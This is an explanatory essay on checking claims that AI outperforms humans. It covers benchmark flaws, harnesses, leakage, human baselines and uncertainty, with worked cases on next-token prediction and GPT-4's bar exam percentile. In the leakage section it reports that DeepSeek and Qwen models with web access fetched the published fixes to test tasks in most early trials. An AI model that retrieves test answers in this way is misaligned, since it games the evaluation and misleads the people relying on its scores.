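# Unsupported numerical claims about AI capabilities, and when to ask for a source

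## What a claim that AI beats humans has to specify

"This model beats 90% of humans at X" is a comparative claim, a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does better or worse than people, or than another system, at some task. The percentage makes it sound like a finding, but to check it a reader would need to know which version of the model took the test and what software surrounded it, what the tasks were and how the testers scored them, who the humans were, whether both sides worked under the same conditions, and how much the number would change if someone repeated the test.

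### The tasks, the scoring and the model

The tasks usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. HumanEval, for example, is a set of short programming problems in which a model earns credit for each program that passes the tests. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, likens benchmarks to standardized tests. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the method to one trick, which is to split the data into a training set and a test set, let developers do what they like with the first, and rank their models on the second. He warns that the scores are misleading "especially when comparing humans and machines". One reason is that a flaw that affects all models alike can leave their ranking intact, but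 it ruins a comparison with people if it doesn't affect them in the same way.

A scoring rule can also overlook something that most readers would care about. In the Divergent Association Task, a quick test of creative thinking, the test-taker lists ten words as different in meaning as possible, and software computes the average distance between them. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared language models with 100,000 people on this task. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best average in their main comparison, and 70% of its lists contained the word "microscope". The commonest word among the humans, "car", appeared in 1.4% of lists. Because the rule scores each list by itself, repetition costs a model nothing. (It doesn't explain GPT-4's lead either. When the researchers turned up the randomness of its output, it repeated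 itself less and scored higher.)

Faulty scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real problems from open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. The auditors found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of these tasks, and many of those tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later audited it too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

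The claim also has to specify the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and budget that testers give the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in one harness and 55.4% in another, and argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this holds in general. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated some runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same setup. A few pairings showed real effects, but in opposite directions. The harness OpenCode trailed both others by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of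 them by 14 points with another.

A gap between two harnesses, each run once, may be partly noise. But a reader can't guess which pairings are the exceptions, so a claim about a model has to name the harness either way. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) adds the tools the model could use and the policy on retries and time limits to the list. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to record the model version, the company that served it and every setting. Without these details, it may be impossible to interpret or reproduce the results later.

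### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the answers reaches the model before or during the test. For example, a model's training data might contain HumanEval's problems and their solutions. OpenAI compares this to giving students the questions and answers before an exam.

A model's rank can depend on whether it has already seen the test questions. In an experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) a few solved examples and one new question, then let them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions and answers from the same test, including a typo in the original. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval this way. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four to last.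 That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway, but the researchers counted only complete matches, so they may have missed some leaks.

Answers can also leak during the test. In early runs, Liu and Han left the models connected to the web, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of their trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the connection. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that surveys that define contamination as overlap between training and test data leave out this kind of leakage.

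### The people and their conditions

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people, called the reference group, on the same tasks that the AI system gets. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists in the relevant field average about 70% and leading models score 85 to 88%, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). The reference group there is the specialists. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, instead calls for a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. "Human level" could refer to either group. Romero and colleagues complain that researchers often settle for whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowd workers.

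The human baseline depends on how you calculate it, even when the same people take the test. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) lists several methods, including the average over individual people, a majority vote, and an "expert" ceiling that often comes from testing the researchers who built the benchmark. The choice of method can determine whether a model beats the baseline. Suppose five people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right about 94% of the time, so a model that gets 90% right beats each person but not the majority vote.

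The claim also has to specify the test conditions, and Burnell and colleagues ask for humans and AI to have identical instructions, answer formats and access to tools. That is harder when a model comes with a harness, and they compare crediting the model with its harness's abilities to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites an older warning that differences in how humans and machines receive a task can hide what either is able to do.

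The "human" in a comparison with AI can be far from what a reader would assume. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, with the same Claude Opus 4.8 model that powered the AI agent. The agent did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. Comparing it with people who have an AI assistant is sensible for some purposes but tells us little about unaided people. Reporting checklists cover such details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), for instance, includes the number, qualifications and recruitment of the human participants and the time they had.

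### Uncertainty

A confidence interval is a range of values compatible with the data, given the number of people and questions sampled. If a model answers 18 of 20 questions correctly, it scores 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. With 900 correct out of 1,000, the score is the same but the interval narrows to 88% to 92%.

These ranges come from the Wilson method, which *CogniLoad* (2025) uses for its own error bars. With *p* for the share of correct answers, *n* for the number of questions and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends are

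(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives an upper end of 103% for 18 out of 20, which is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using that kind of formula with fewer than a few hundred data points, and one of its examples is a real benchmark with 20 questions.

The human baseline is also uncertain, which people forget more easily. If a model outscores nine out of ten people drawn at random, the same method gives an interval from about 60% to 98% for the share of the population it outscores. The sample is therefore too small to support "beats 90% of humans" as a claim about people in general. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accordingly wants human baselines, as well as model scores, to be statistically robust. These intervals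 don't account for leakage, bad questions or a test that measures the wrong thing.

### Average person, average expert, best expert

"Better than the average person", "better than the average expert" and "better than every expert" are different claims, and a single score can make the first true and the other two false. In an invented example, ten people sit a test marked out of 100. Seven have no special training and score 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 50 and 55. Three are experts and score 75, 85 and 95. The ten average 56 and the experts average 85, so an AI that scores between 56 and 85 meets only the first claim.

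| Model's score | Above the average person (56)? | Above the average expert (85)? | Above every expert (95)? | Share of the ten it outscores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | yes | no | no | 70% |
| 88 | yes | yes | no | 90% |
| 97 | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

A model that scores 88 points beats 90% of these humans but loses to one of the three experts. The percentage also depends on which people are included. Without the experts, a model that scores 70 beats everyone. "Average" can mean either the mean, which the experts raise to 56, or the median, which is 50, so a model that scores 53 is above the median but below the mean.

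In the study of 100,000 people by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4's average score at its most random setting was higher than 72% of the human scores. Several leading models beat the human average, but none of the models they tested, released up to June 2025, reached the average of the top half of people, let alone the top tenth. Both results can be true because the average of the top half sits near the 79th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. A writer could honestly report from this one dataset either that AI beats people at the task or that people beat AI.

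A claim that AI beats humans has to specify the task and whether the comparison is with average people or the best performers. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) compared GPT-4 with 151 participants. The title of their paper calls AI language models "more creative than humans on divergent thinking tasks", which includes the task but not which humans. A later review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), supports the narrower claim that language models exceed average human performance on such tasks in most independent comparisons, while the best people stay ahead in large samples.

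"Best human" also needs a qualifier, because the top score usually rises as the sample grows. The best human in *MANBench* (2025), a test that combines images and text, is a 21-year-old student with a background in mathematics and programming contests, and the paper states that this student's performance is not the highest in the world. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample maximum for their strictest comparison, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A benchmark should at least disclose whether its human score comes from an average group or an expert one, as *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, calls for.

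### Four ways a number can lack support

When a claim comes without a source, a reader can't check it and can only ask for one. Whether the speaker is obliged to answer is a question about the burden of proof.

Sometimes the source cited for a claim does not contain the number. For example, a post might say that a model "beats 90% of humans" and link to a company's announcement that gives the model's score but no human scores. The link makes the claim look better supported than a bare assertion, and only readers who open it will notice the problem. The figure is still unsourced, because nobody can trace it to a measurement.

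People sometimes repeat a source's estimate as if it were a measurement. An estimated human baseline is a score that someone infers from other data or from judgement, without anyone having taken the test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) charts human and AI scores on six benchmarks. For two of them, simulated office work and household tasks for robots, the human bar is at 100% because the designers chose tasks that people routinely do. A note under the chart explains this, but the bar looks the same as the measured ones, so anyone who copies it without the note presents an assumption as a result. Romero and colleagues use a language model to convert the results of particular test-takers into success rates for the world's population. They present these as extrapolations and check the method against subgroups with known scores. Someone could still easily cite such work for the claim that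 "only 5% of humanity could solve this", even though nobody had measured that figure.

The hardest case to spot is an accurate measurement that doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. For example, high scores on SWE-bench Verified don't show that AI can do a software engineer's job. According to the research group Epoch AI, around 90% of the tasks are fixes that an experienced engineer could finish in under an hour, so the benchmark mostly tests simple edits to existing code. (Those times are estimates, and the evaluation organisation METR found them too optimistic.) A reader has to compare the test's tasks with the claim, since finding the number in the source won't reveal the problem.

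### Unsupported claims and outdated ones

An unsupported claim may still be true. Someone could correctly say, without citing a source, that current models beat nearly everyone at recalling the capitals of the world. The missing source leaves readers with one less reason to believe the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Similarly, if test questions leaked into a model's training data, its score doesn't show how capable the model is, and its ability may still be high.

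Claims that AI is bad at something also go out of date quickly. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and ranked the models on an index of overall capability. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which is one major version newer and one tier higher. Many of the test dates used are guesses, because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could examine stated one. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a ranked model, the gap was smaller, at 3.52 points.

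Still, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Testing a small, cheap model without tools does not show that AI in general fails at diagnosis. They acknowledge that they did not rerun the tests and that a better model might have failed too.

Even a sound result can go out of date within months. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was solving about 93% of the 492 tasks that Liu and Han could use in their runs. Leakage may account for part of that, since every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some tasks from memory. But a writer who said that autumn that AI fails a fifth of these tasks was making a false claim, even if they quoted a real source correctly.

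## Next-word prediction: a comparison that was assumed, then measured

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, assigns a probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary at each step. Training raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. Companies then train the model to answer questions or follow instructions.

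Before 2022, a widely cited claim held that people were better than language models at predicting the next word, but it rested on a number that didn't come from asking people to predict words. Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and Lawrence Chan then ran two experiments and described them in a forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). With Euan McLean, they turned the post into a paper, *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), and a journal published a revised version in 2024.

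### Two ways to score a prediction

Top-1 accuracy is the share of tokens for which the predictor's first choice was right. It ignores how confident the predictor was. Perplexity takes the confidence into account. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the predictor gave to the *n* tokens that really came next, then

perplexity = 2^*L*, where *L* = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ) / *n*.

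If the three correct tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the three terms would be 1, 3.32 and 2.32 bits. Their average is 2.21, so the perplexity is 2^2.21, or about 4.6. The predictor did as well as someone guessing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor scores 1. A confident mistake raises the perplexity sharply. If the last probability had been 0.002 instead of 0.2, the perplexity would have been 21.5.

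Perplexity also depends on whether it is calculated per token or per word. If a model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2 per token but 4 per word. Two perplexities are comparable only if they come from similar text and use the same unit.

### Where the figure of 12 came from

In a 2020 presentation on GPT-3, Steve Omohundro listed perplexities of 35.8 for GPT-2, 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for humans. A commenter on a forum thread, *where is human level on text prediction gpts task*, found that the GPT-3 score came from one dataset, the Penn Treebank, and the human score from another, the One Billion Word benchmark. GPT-3 had no published score on that benchmark because its developers had dropped the test over contamination.

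People in the thread disagreed about whether GPT-3 was better or worse than humans at next-word prediction. One thought it was "still substantially short of human performance", and another thought it was probably well past human level. A third assumed that a human-level predictor would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power, and estimated that one might arrive in 2027 or, on other assumptions, 2038. The person who had asked the question wanted to know because predicting internet text as well as a human might require human-level general intelligence, an idea that would be wrong if GPT-3 could already do it.

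The figure of 12 comes from a 2017 paper by Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues. As Shlegeris and colleagues describe the method, people rated sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"), and the researchers divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s. They fitted a cubic curve relating this ratio to perplexity for their language models, the best of which was a small network of an older type. Then they extended the curve far beyond those models to estimate a perplexity for humans.

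This makes 12 an estimated baseline. Shlegeris and colleagues consider the dataset mismatch a small problem, since GPT-2 does only slightly worse on one dataset than on the other, but they call the extrapolation fatal. A cubic curve can take almost any value outside the range of the data it was fitted to. The ratio is also fragile, because it would have been infinite if no rater had given a human sentence a 0. A writer can also produce natural-looking sentences without being good at guessing what other people will write next.

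A second number in circulation had even less support. OpenAI put human perplexity at about 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a single word using broad context, but gave no source. GPT-3 scored 3 on the same test. Shlegeris and colleagues suspect the human figure was an educated guess based on how the dataset was built.

Existing measurements suggested the opposite. In a neuroscience study by Ariel Goldstein and colleagues, the pooled guesses of 50 people got 28% of the words in a podcast transcript right, compared with 36% for GPT-2. Researchers in the field also told Shlegeris, Roger and Chan that the superiority of models was common knowledge there, though evidently not everyone who quoted the figure of 12 knew this.

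### The guessing game

For the first experiment, the team built a website that showed players a random passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Players typed the token they thought most likely to come next, saw the right answer, and then guessed the following token. The 60 players were staff and advisors of Redwood Research, the AI safety lab where the work began, and members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. They earned $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses in total. Players could not enter invisible tokens such as line breaks, so the team excluded those questions, 6.3% of the total.

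People got 29% right on average. GPT-3 got 56% on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model with about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. The paper shows the small models' scores on the game only in a graph, but it gives their exact scores on the Pile, another large text collection.

| Predictor | Text | Top-1 accuracy | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 players | OpenWebText | 29% | not measured in this game |
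| The 38 players with at least 50 guesses | OpenWebText | 30% | not measured in this game |
| GPT-3 | OpenWebText | 56% | not given |
| GPT-Neo-125M | The Pile | 48.3% | 29.3 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | The Pile | 54.7% | 17.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | The Pile | 58.0% | 12.5 |

The last row doesn't show that GPT-J matched the old human figure of 12, because one number is per token and the other per word, and the texts differ.

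The GPT-Neo and GPT-J models might have trained on some of the passages in the game, so the team used the Pile to check for leakage. The models' accuracy on passages from their training data was within 0.2 percentage points of their accuracy on passages held back from it, so memorised text can't explain the gap. Chance can't explain it either, because the gap to GPT-3 is 27 points. If the guesses were independent, the 95% interval around the players' 29% would be less than a point either way. The interval must be wider because one player's guesses on the same passage are correlated, but not nearly wide enough to cover the gap.

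GPT-3's score was 49% in the forum post but had risen to 56% by the 2022 preprint from Shlegeris and colleagues. The smallest model tested in the post, from a different family, lost to one player, who had guessed only 70 tokens.

### Estimating human perplexity

Top-1 accuracy doesn't quite measure what language models are trained to do, which is to assign good probabilities to all possible next tokens. Perplexity does, but no person can state 50,000 probabilities for every token. In the second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues therefore asked people to compare two tokens at a time.

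Call the correct token *y*, and let *h*(*y*) be the probability that a person gives it. For any token *x*, let *r*(*x*, *y*) be how many times likelier than *y* the person finds *x*. All the probabilities add up to 1, so adding up the ratios for the whole vocabulary, with *y* itself counting as 1, gives 1/*h*(*y*). In other words,

*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σ *r*(*x*, *y*).

With a vocabulary of three tokens, if one rival seems as likely as *y* and the other seems half as likely, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, and *h*(*y*) is 0.4.

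With the real vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 comparisons for every token. The team cut the number to about ten by letting the smallest version of GPT-2 propose the rivals, since the likeliest tokens make up most of the sum. If *g*(*x*) is the probability that GPT-2 gives to *x*, and it proposes *n* tokens, the estimate becomes

*h*(*y*) ≈ 1 / ((1/*n*) Σ *r*(*x*, *y*) / *g*(*x*)).

Dividing by *g*(*x*) corrects for the fact that GPT-2 proposes its favourites more often.

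A player saw up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token, *x* and *y*, one real and one from GPT-2. The player then chose one of 11 probabilities between 1% and 99% that *x* was real. An answer of 80% means the player considers *x* four times as likely as *y* to come next. With unweighted scoring, a player who thinks GPT-2 imitates web text perfectly should answer 50% every time, which would not show which token they expected. The team therefore weighted the points by *g*, the probability GPT-2 gives a token. A player who answers *p* earns *g*(*x*) log *p* if *x* is real and *g*(*y*) log(1 − *p*) if *y* is. This makes it best to answer as if GPT-2 had played no part in choosing the candidates.

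The experiment drew 54 participants from the same two groups. Nineteen of them finished a set of 40 questions and 11 finished a set of 80, which makes 1,640 comparisons. The team ran GPT-2 small and medium and a tiny two-layer model of their own through the same procedure, including a version in which the models had to round their answers to the same 11 options. Human perplexity came out higher, which means worse, than that of the models. The paper gives it only as a point on a graph, so any exact "human perplexity" that someone quotes from it is a reading of a chart. (Its abstract also names GPT-2-large, which is not among the models in the methods section.)

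This is weaker evidence than the guessing game. It covers only 120 pairs of a passage and a correct token, and it assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, which the forum post calls "dubious". Some players found the scoring hard to follow. The formula also tends to underestimate perplexity. In a test with about 40 proposed tokens per passage, the error reached half a bit, or a factor of 1.4 in perplexity, and the experiment used only about ten tokens per passage. The error grows as a predictor's choices diverge from GPT-2's, so the formula probably overstates how well people did.

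But people lose points for poor calibration. Someone who says 99% when 90% would be right loses heavily, even if they know which word fits. One commenter scored 747 points on the 40 questions, just behind GPT-2 small at 755 and far ahead of the two-layer model at −55, and found that most of the difficulty was in deciding how confident to be. Another scored 175, against 921 for the two-layer model. When the team rounded everyone's answers more coarsely, the models did much worse and people did about the same, which suggests that people made little use of the finer options.

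The result also seemed to conflict with Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate that English text contains 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character, which corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 7 to 60 per token. Shannon based his estimate on guesses by his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, replied that Shannon was trying to bound the performance of an ideal predictor, and that a later study by Cover and King, in which people bet on the next letter, had produced a higher estimate. The team added a correction to the post but pointed out that badly calibrated people would also do poorly in a betting game.

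### Which objections change the conclusion

Several of the post's 60 comments disputed that the contest was fair. One pointed out that when people call the Go program AlphaGo superhuman, they compare it with players who trained for years and were the best of a large population. Nobody has practised token prediction like that. The seven players who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, still scored only 26% to 32%. That makes quick improvement unlikely, but it is little evidence of what a year of training would do. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that practised people might beat small models, but think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger ones. They didn't test any experts, so the second claim is a judgement, and their result compares models only with people who had a few hours' practice at most.

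The complaint about unfamiliar tokens weakened the result more. Players thought in words, but the game used GPT-2's tokens, which often begin with a space or stop in the middle of a word. During peer review, Roger recalculated the scores using only tokens that were whole words, which made up 62% of the data, and the gap between people and models shrank considerably. Some of that change may come from the filter itself, which removes many rare names that models know and people don't. Roger wrote under the original post that its results had been "slightly overstated". He seems to have given up the claim that GPT-2 small is clearly better than people, although the journal version still makes it. He remained confident that people do much worse than the smallest models used in practice to generate text, and gave one with 1.6 billion parameters as an example.

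Commenters argued at greater length about whether the game measured human prediction at all. One said that the brain's language areas constantly predict words, but that a player has to turn those predictions into a conscious guess and a mouse click, with almost no training. This commenter thought a fair test would connect GPT-3 to a robot and have it play on the same screen, and that GPT-3 would then score about zero. Another replied that people accept that a calculator is better at arithmetic without requiring it to read the sums off a page.

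The critic also argued that people must be better than GPT-3 at prediction because they are better at skills that grow out of it, such as reading and mathematics. This inference is weak because perplexity also depends on guessing details such as whether a writer will put "that's" or "that is", which a person can ignore and still understand the text fully. People could therefore understand the meaning better than GPT-3 and still have worse perplexity. The objection would matter for a claim about what the brain computes, but it doesn't refute the paper's claim, which is about what people can do when asked for the next token.

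Barnett objected to the choice of measure and proposed asking instead how good a model has to be before human judges can no longer tell a long passage of its text from a real one. He argued that we build language models to write, and that nobody would call a tennis robot superhuman because it predicts a champion's next muscle movement better than other people can. The team replied that his test resembled the one behind the figure of 12, and that they wanted to compare people and models on the task the models had trained on. GPT-2 small wrote much worse than people but still seemed to beat them at prediction. The team's explanation was that a writer needs only one sensible way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all the ways that other writers might.

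Another commenter objected to using human writing as the standard, because if the goal is to produce whatever humans would produce, humans are perfect at it by definition and no model can be better. Barnett's test counts against the post's wording, "wildly superhuman at language modeling", which many readers would take to include writing, though it doesn't show that the experiments were wrong. The journal version calls models superhuman "at the task they're trained on".

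Shlegeris and colleagues had a reason to compare people with a model on the model's own training task. They cared about interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model, and a model that predicts text better than its investigators probably relies on knowledge they lack. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but it would be a poor way to judge who writes better articles. (Matching the conditions for both sides is a separate issue, discussed under reporting standards.) The evidence supports little more than the claim that people with a few hours' practice predict the next token of web text less accurately than language models of about a billion parameters or more.

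### The same gap in the study of reading

Psychologists reached a similar conclusion in a different way. People read predictable words faster, so researchers use language models to estimate how predictable each word is and check the estimates against reading times. In the older method, the cloze task, people complete a sentence such as "I purchased a". Measuring the difference in probability between two unlikely answers with this method could take millions of participants, whereas a model gives a probability for every word.

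For some years, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. From around 2022, that relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that this is because large models now predict words that ordinary readers can't, which makes the models poor stand-ins for those readers. They treat the models' superiority at prediction as established, and as a problem.

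They attribute the models' advantage mainly to memory. A model trained on text that gives Elvis Presley's birthplace predicts the word "Tupelo", while many readers never learned the fact or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models also keep an exact record of the text in front of them, so when a passage repeats, they give its words probabilities close to 1. People are much worse at predicting the repeated words.

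Reading times help test the complaint that the guessing game missed what the brain predicts, because readers don't have to name a token or state a probability. If readers' unspoken expectations were as sharp as a large model's, they should read faster at the words the model predicts confidently, and often they don't. But the complaint has some merit. According to *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), small language models have typically explained reading difficulty better than people's own cloze answers do, so those answers evidently leave out some of what people expect.

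Measuring how closely models agree with people also doesn't show which of them predicts the next word more accurately. In *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction*, three models matched human guesses closely overall but gave too little probability to the words that people often guessed. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) adds that models can correlate about equally well with human answers and still differ greatly from people and from each other.

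Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their memory explanation "observational and preliminary". Most of it comes from people reading ordinary texts, with no control over what they knew or had to remember. Limiting a model's access to earlier words usually improves its match with reading times, but they also cite a study in which a human-like fading memory made the match worse. They propose timing people as they read sentences about real people and places, then asking whether they already knew the facts. They also suggest having people read stories that depend on remembering a list or a character's name, and varying the length of the list and the amount of text in between.

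## GPT-4 and the bar exam: a percentile and the people behind it

Most US states require law graduates to pass a bar exam before they can practise. Thousands of people take one every year, so an AI's score can be compared with real human scores, but the result depends on which test-takers you count.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model's score on a simulated bar exam "around the top 10% of test takers". The score has held up fairly well, but the percentile came from comparing GPT-4 with an unusually weak group of candidates.

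### The test and the grading

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use, lasts 12 hours and is scored out of 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from writing, with 120 points for six essays and 80 for two longer tasks, such as drafting a legal memo from supplied documents. Each state sets its own pass mark between 260 and 273, most commonly 270.

OpenAI's table lists a bar exam score of 298 ("~90th" percentile) for GPT-4 and 213 ("~10th") for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Outside collaborators ran the exam, and *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2023) describes how. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the legal AI company Casetext. According to LawSites (2023), Casetext had recently launched a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4, so it had an interest in the result.

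For the multiple-choice part, the team used a full-length practice exam from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the real one. GPT-4 got 75.7% right, compared with about 68% for the average human. For the written part, the team gave the model the July 2022 questions, one subquestion at a time. Two of the authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the answers against sample answers from candidates who had passed. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6. Its total score was 297 (157 + 84 + 56), and the team noted that its best prompt would have raised this to at least 298.

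### How the percentile spread

OpenAI's report cites score distributions for other exams, such as the SAT, but none for the bar exam. Katz and colleagues mention a percentile only in a footnote, where they place GPT-4 near the 90th using an online chart from "a recent exam administration". They don't name the state or the date.

The press repeated the number widely. ABA Journal published *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. The Forbes headline was "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar", although most people who sit the exam are not lawyers yet. Karen Sloan, a reporter, quoted the bar examiners' response that attorneys have skills that "AI cannot currently match", a comparison that an exam score can't confirm or refute.

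### Why February flattered GPT-4

Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, did the first detailed check. He posted a first version of his paper, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, in May 2023, and a journal published the final one the following year. Martínez (2024) explains that the bar examiners don't publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam. The best-known substitutes are charts that Illinois released until 2019 for its own, similar exam. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, but on the July 2018 chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th. GPT-4 would have needed about 320 points to reach the 90th percentile in July.

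Different people take the two sittings, because many who fail in July try again in February. Of the 710 people who took the Illinois exam in February 2021, 426 were repeat takers. Repeat takers also do worse. In February 2023, 35% of them passed in Illinois, compared with 62% of first-time takers. On the charts Martínez used, the median candidate scored about 264 in February and 282 in July.

The July exam also includes repeat takers. Nationally, they make up about 23% of the candidates and score 16 points lower than first-time takers on the multiple-choice part. Martínez therefore estimated how GPT-4 compares with first-time takers alone.

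No one publishes a full distribution of their scores, so he reconstructed one. First-time takers average 143.8 out of 200 on multiple choice, and examiners scale the written part to match, which gives a mean of 287.6 overall. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its standard deviation from the share of first-time takers who fail in New York:

σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*,

where *x* is New York's pass mark, μ is the mean, and *z* is the point on a standard bell curve that has the same share of people below it. His results imply a σ of about 35. A score of 298 is then (298 − 287.6)/35, or about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, and 62% of first-time takers fall below it.

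### One score in different groups

A percentile is the share of a reference group that scores below a given result, so the same score can have different percentiles in different groups. In a group of 100 first-time takers who match Martínez's estimates, 62 score below GPT-4's 298, which puts it at the 62nd percentile. Thirty-one of them score below 270 and fail. Of the 69 who pass, 31 score below 298, which puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile of that smaller group (31/69).

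Putting the people who failed back in and adding 150 repeat takers, to match the mix in Illinois in February 2021, makes a group of 250. If GPT-4 outscores 135 of the repeat takers, it beats 197 people in the group and rises to the 79th percentile.

Even if GPT-4 outscored all 150 repeat takers, it would reach only the 85th percentile. Repeat takers therefore can't account for the whole gap between the 62nd and 90th percentiles, unless their share was much higher in 2019. First-time takers in February were probably also weaker than those in July. In Illinois in 2023, 62% of February's first-time takers passed, compared with 68% of all July candidates, including repeat takers.

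Martínez's percentiles for GPT-4 are as follows.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers (estimated) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed (estimated) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

In his results, Martínez puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile among those who passed, but his abstract says 48th. The 48th may come from using a score of 300 instead of 298. With a 300, GPT-4 would beat 64 of every 100 first-time takers. Of those 64, 31 failed the exam, so GPT-4 would beat 33 of the 69 who passed, or about 48%. OpenAI reported a score of 298, so the 45th percentile is the right figure.

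The 15th percentile for writing is the least reliable number in the table. To get it, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 out of 200 on the written part, as if they had all failed the exam. He calls that assumption implausible, because a candidate can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers, but he expects the errors to balance out across the two parts. The assumption probably makes the writing percentile somewhat too low, since some people with weak essays did pass.

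The right comparison group depends on the claim. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as preferring first-time takers, or those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. He also points out that candidates gain little by scoring above the pass mark. Some of those who passed might have scored higher if it had mattered, which weakens the second comparison. The exam tests general law and leaves out much of what lawyers do, so none of these percentiles would justify selling a "robot lawyer", as the company DoNotPay did.

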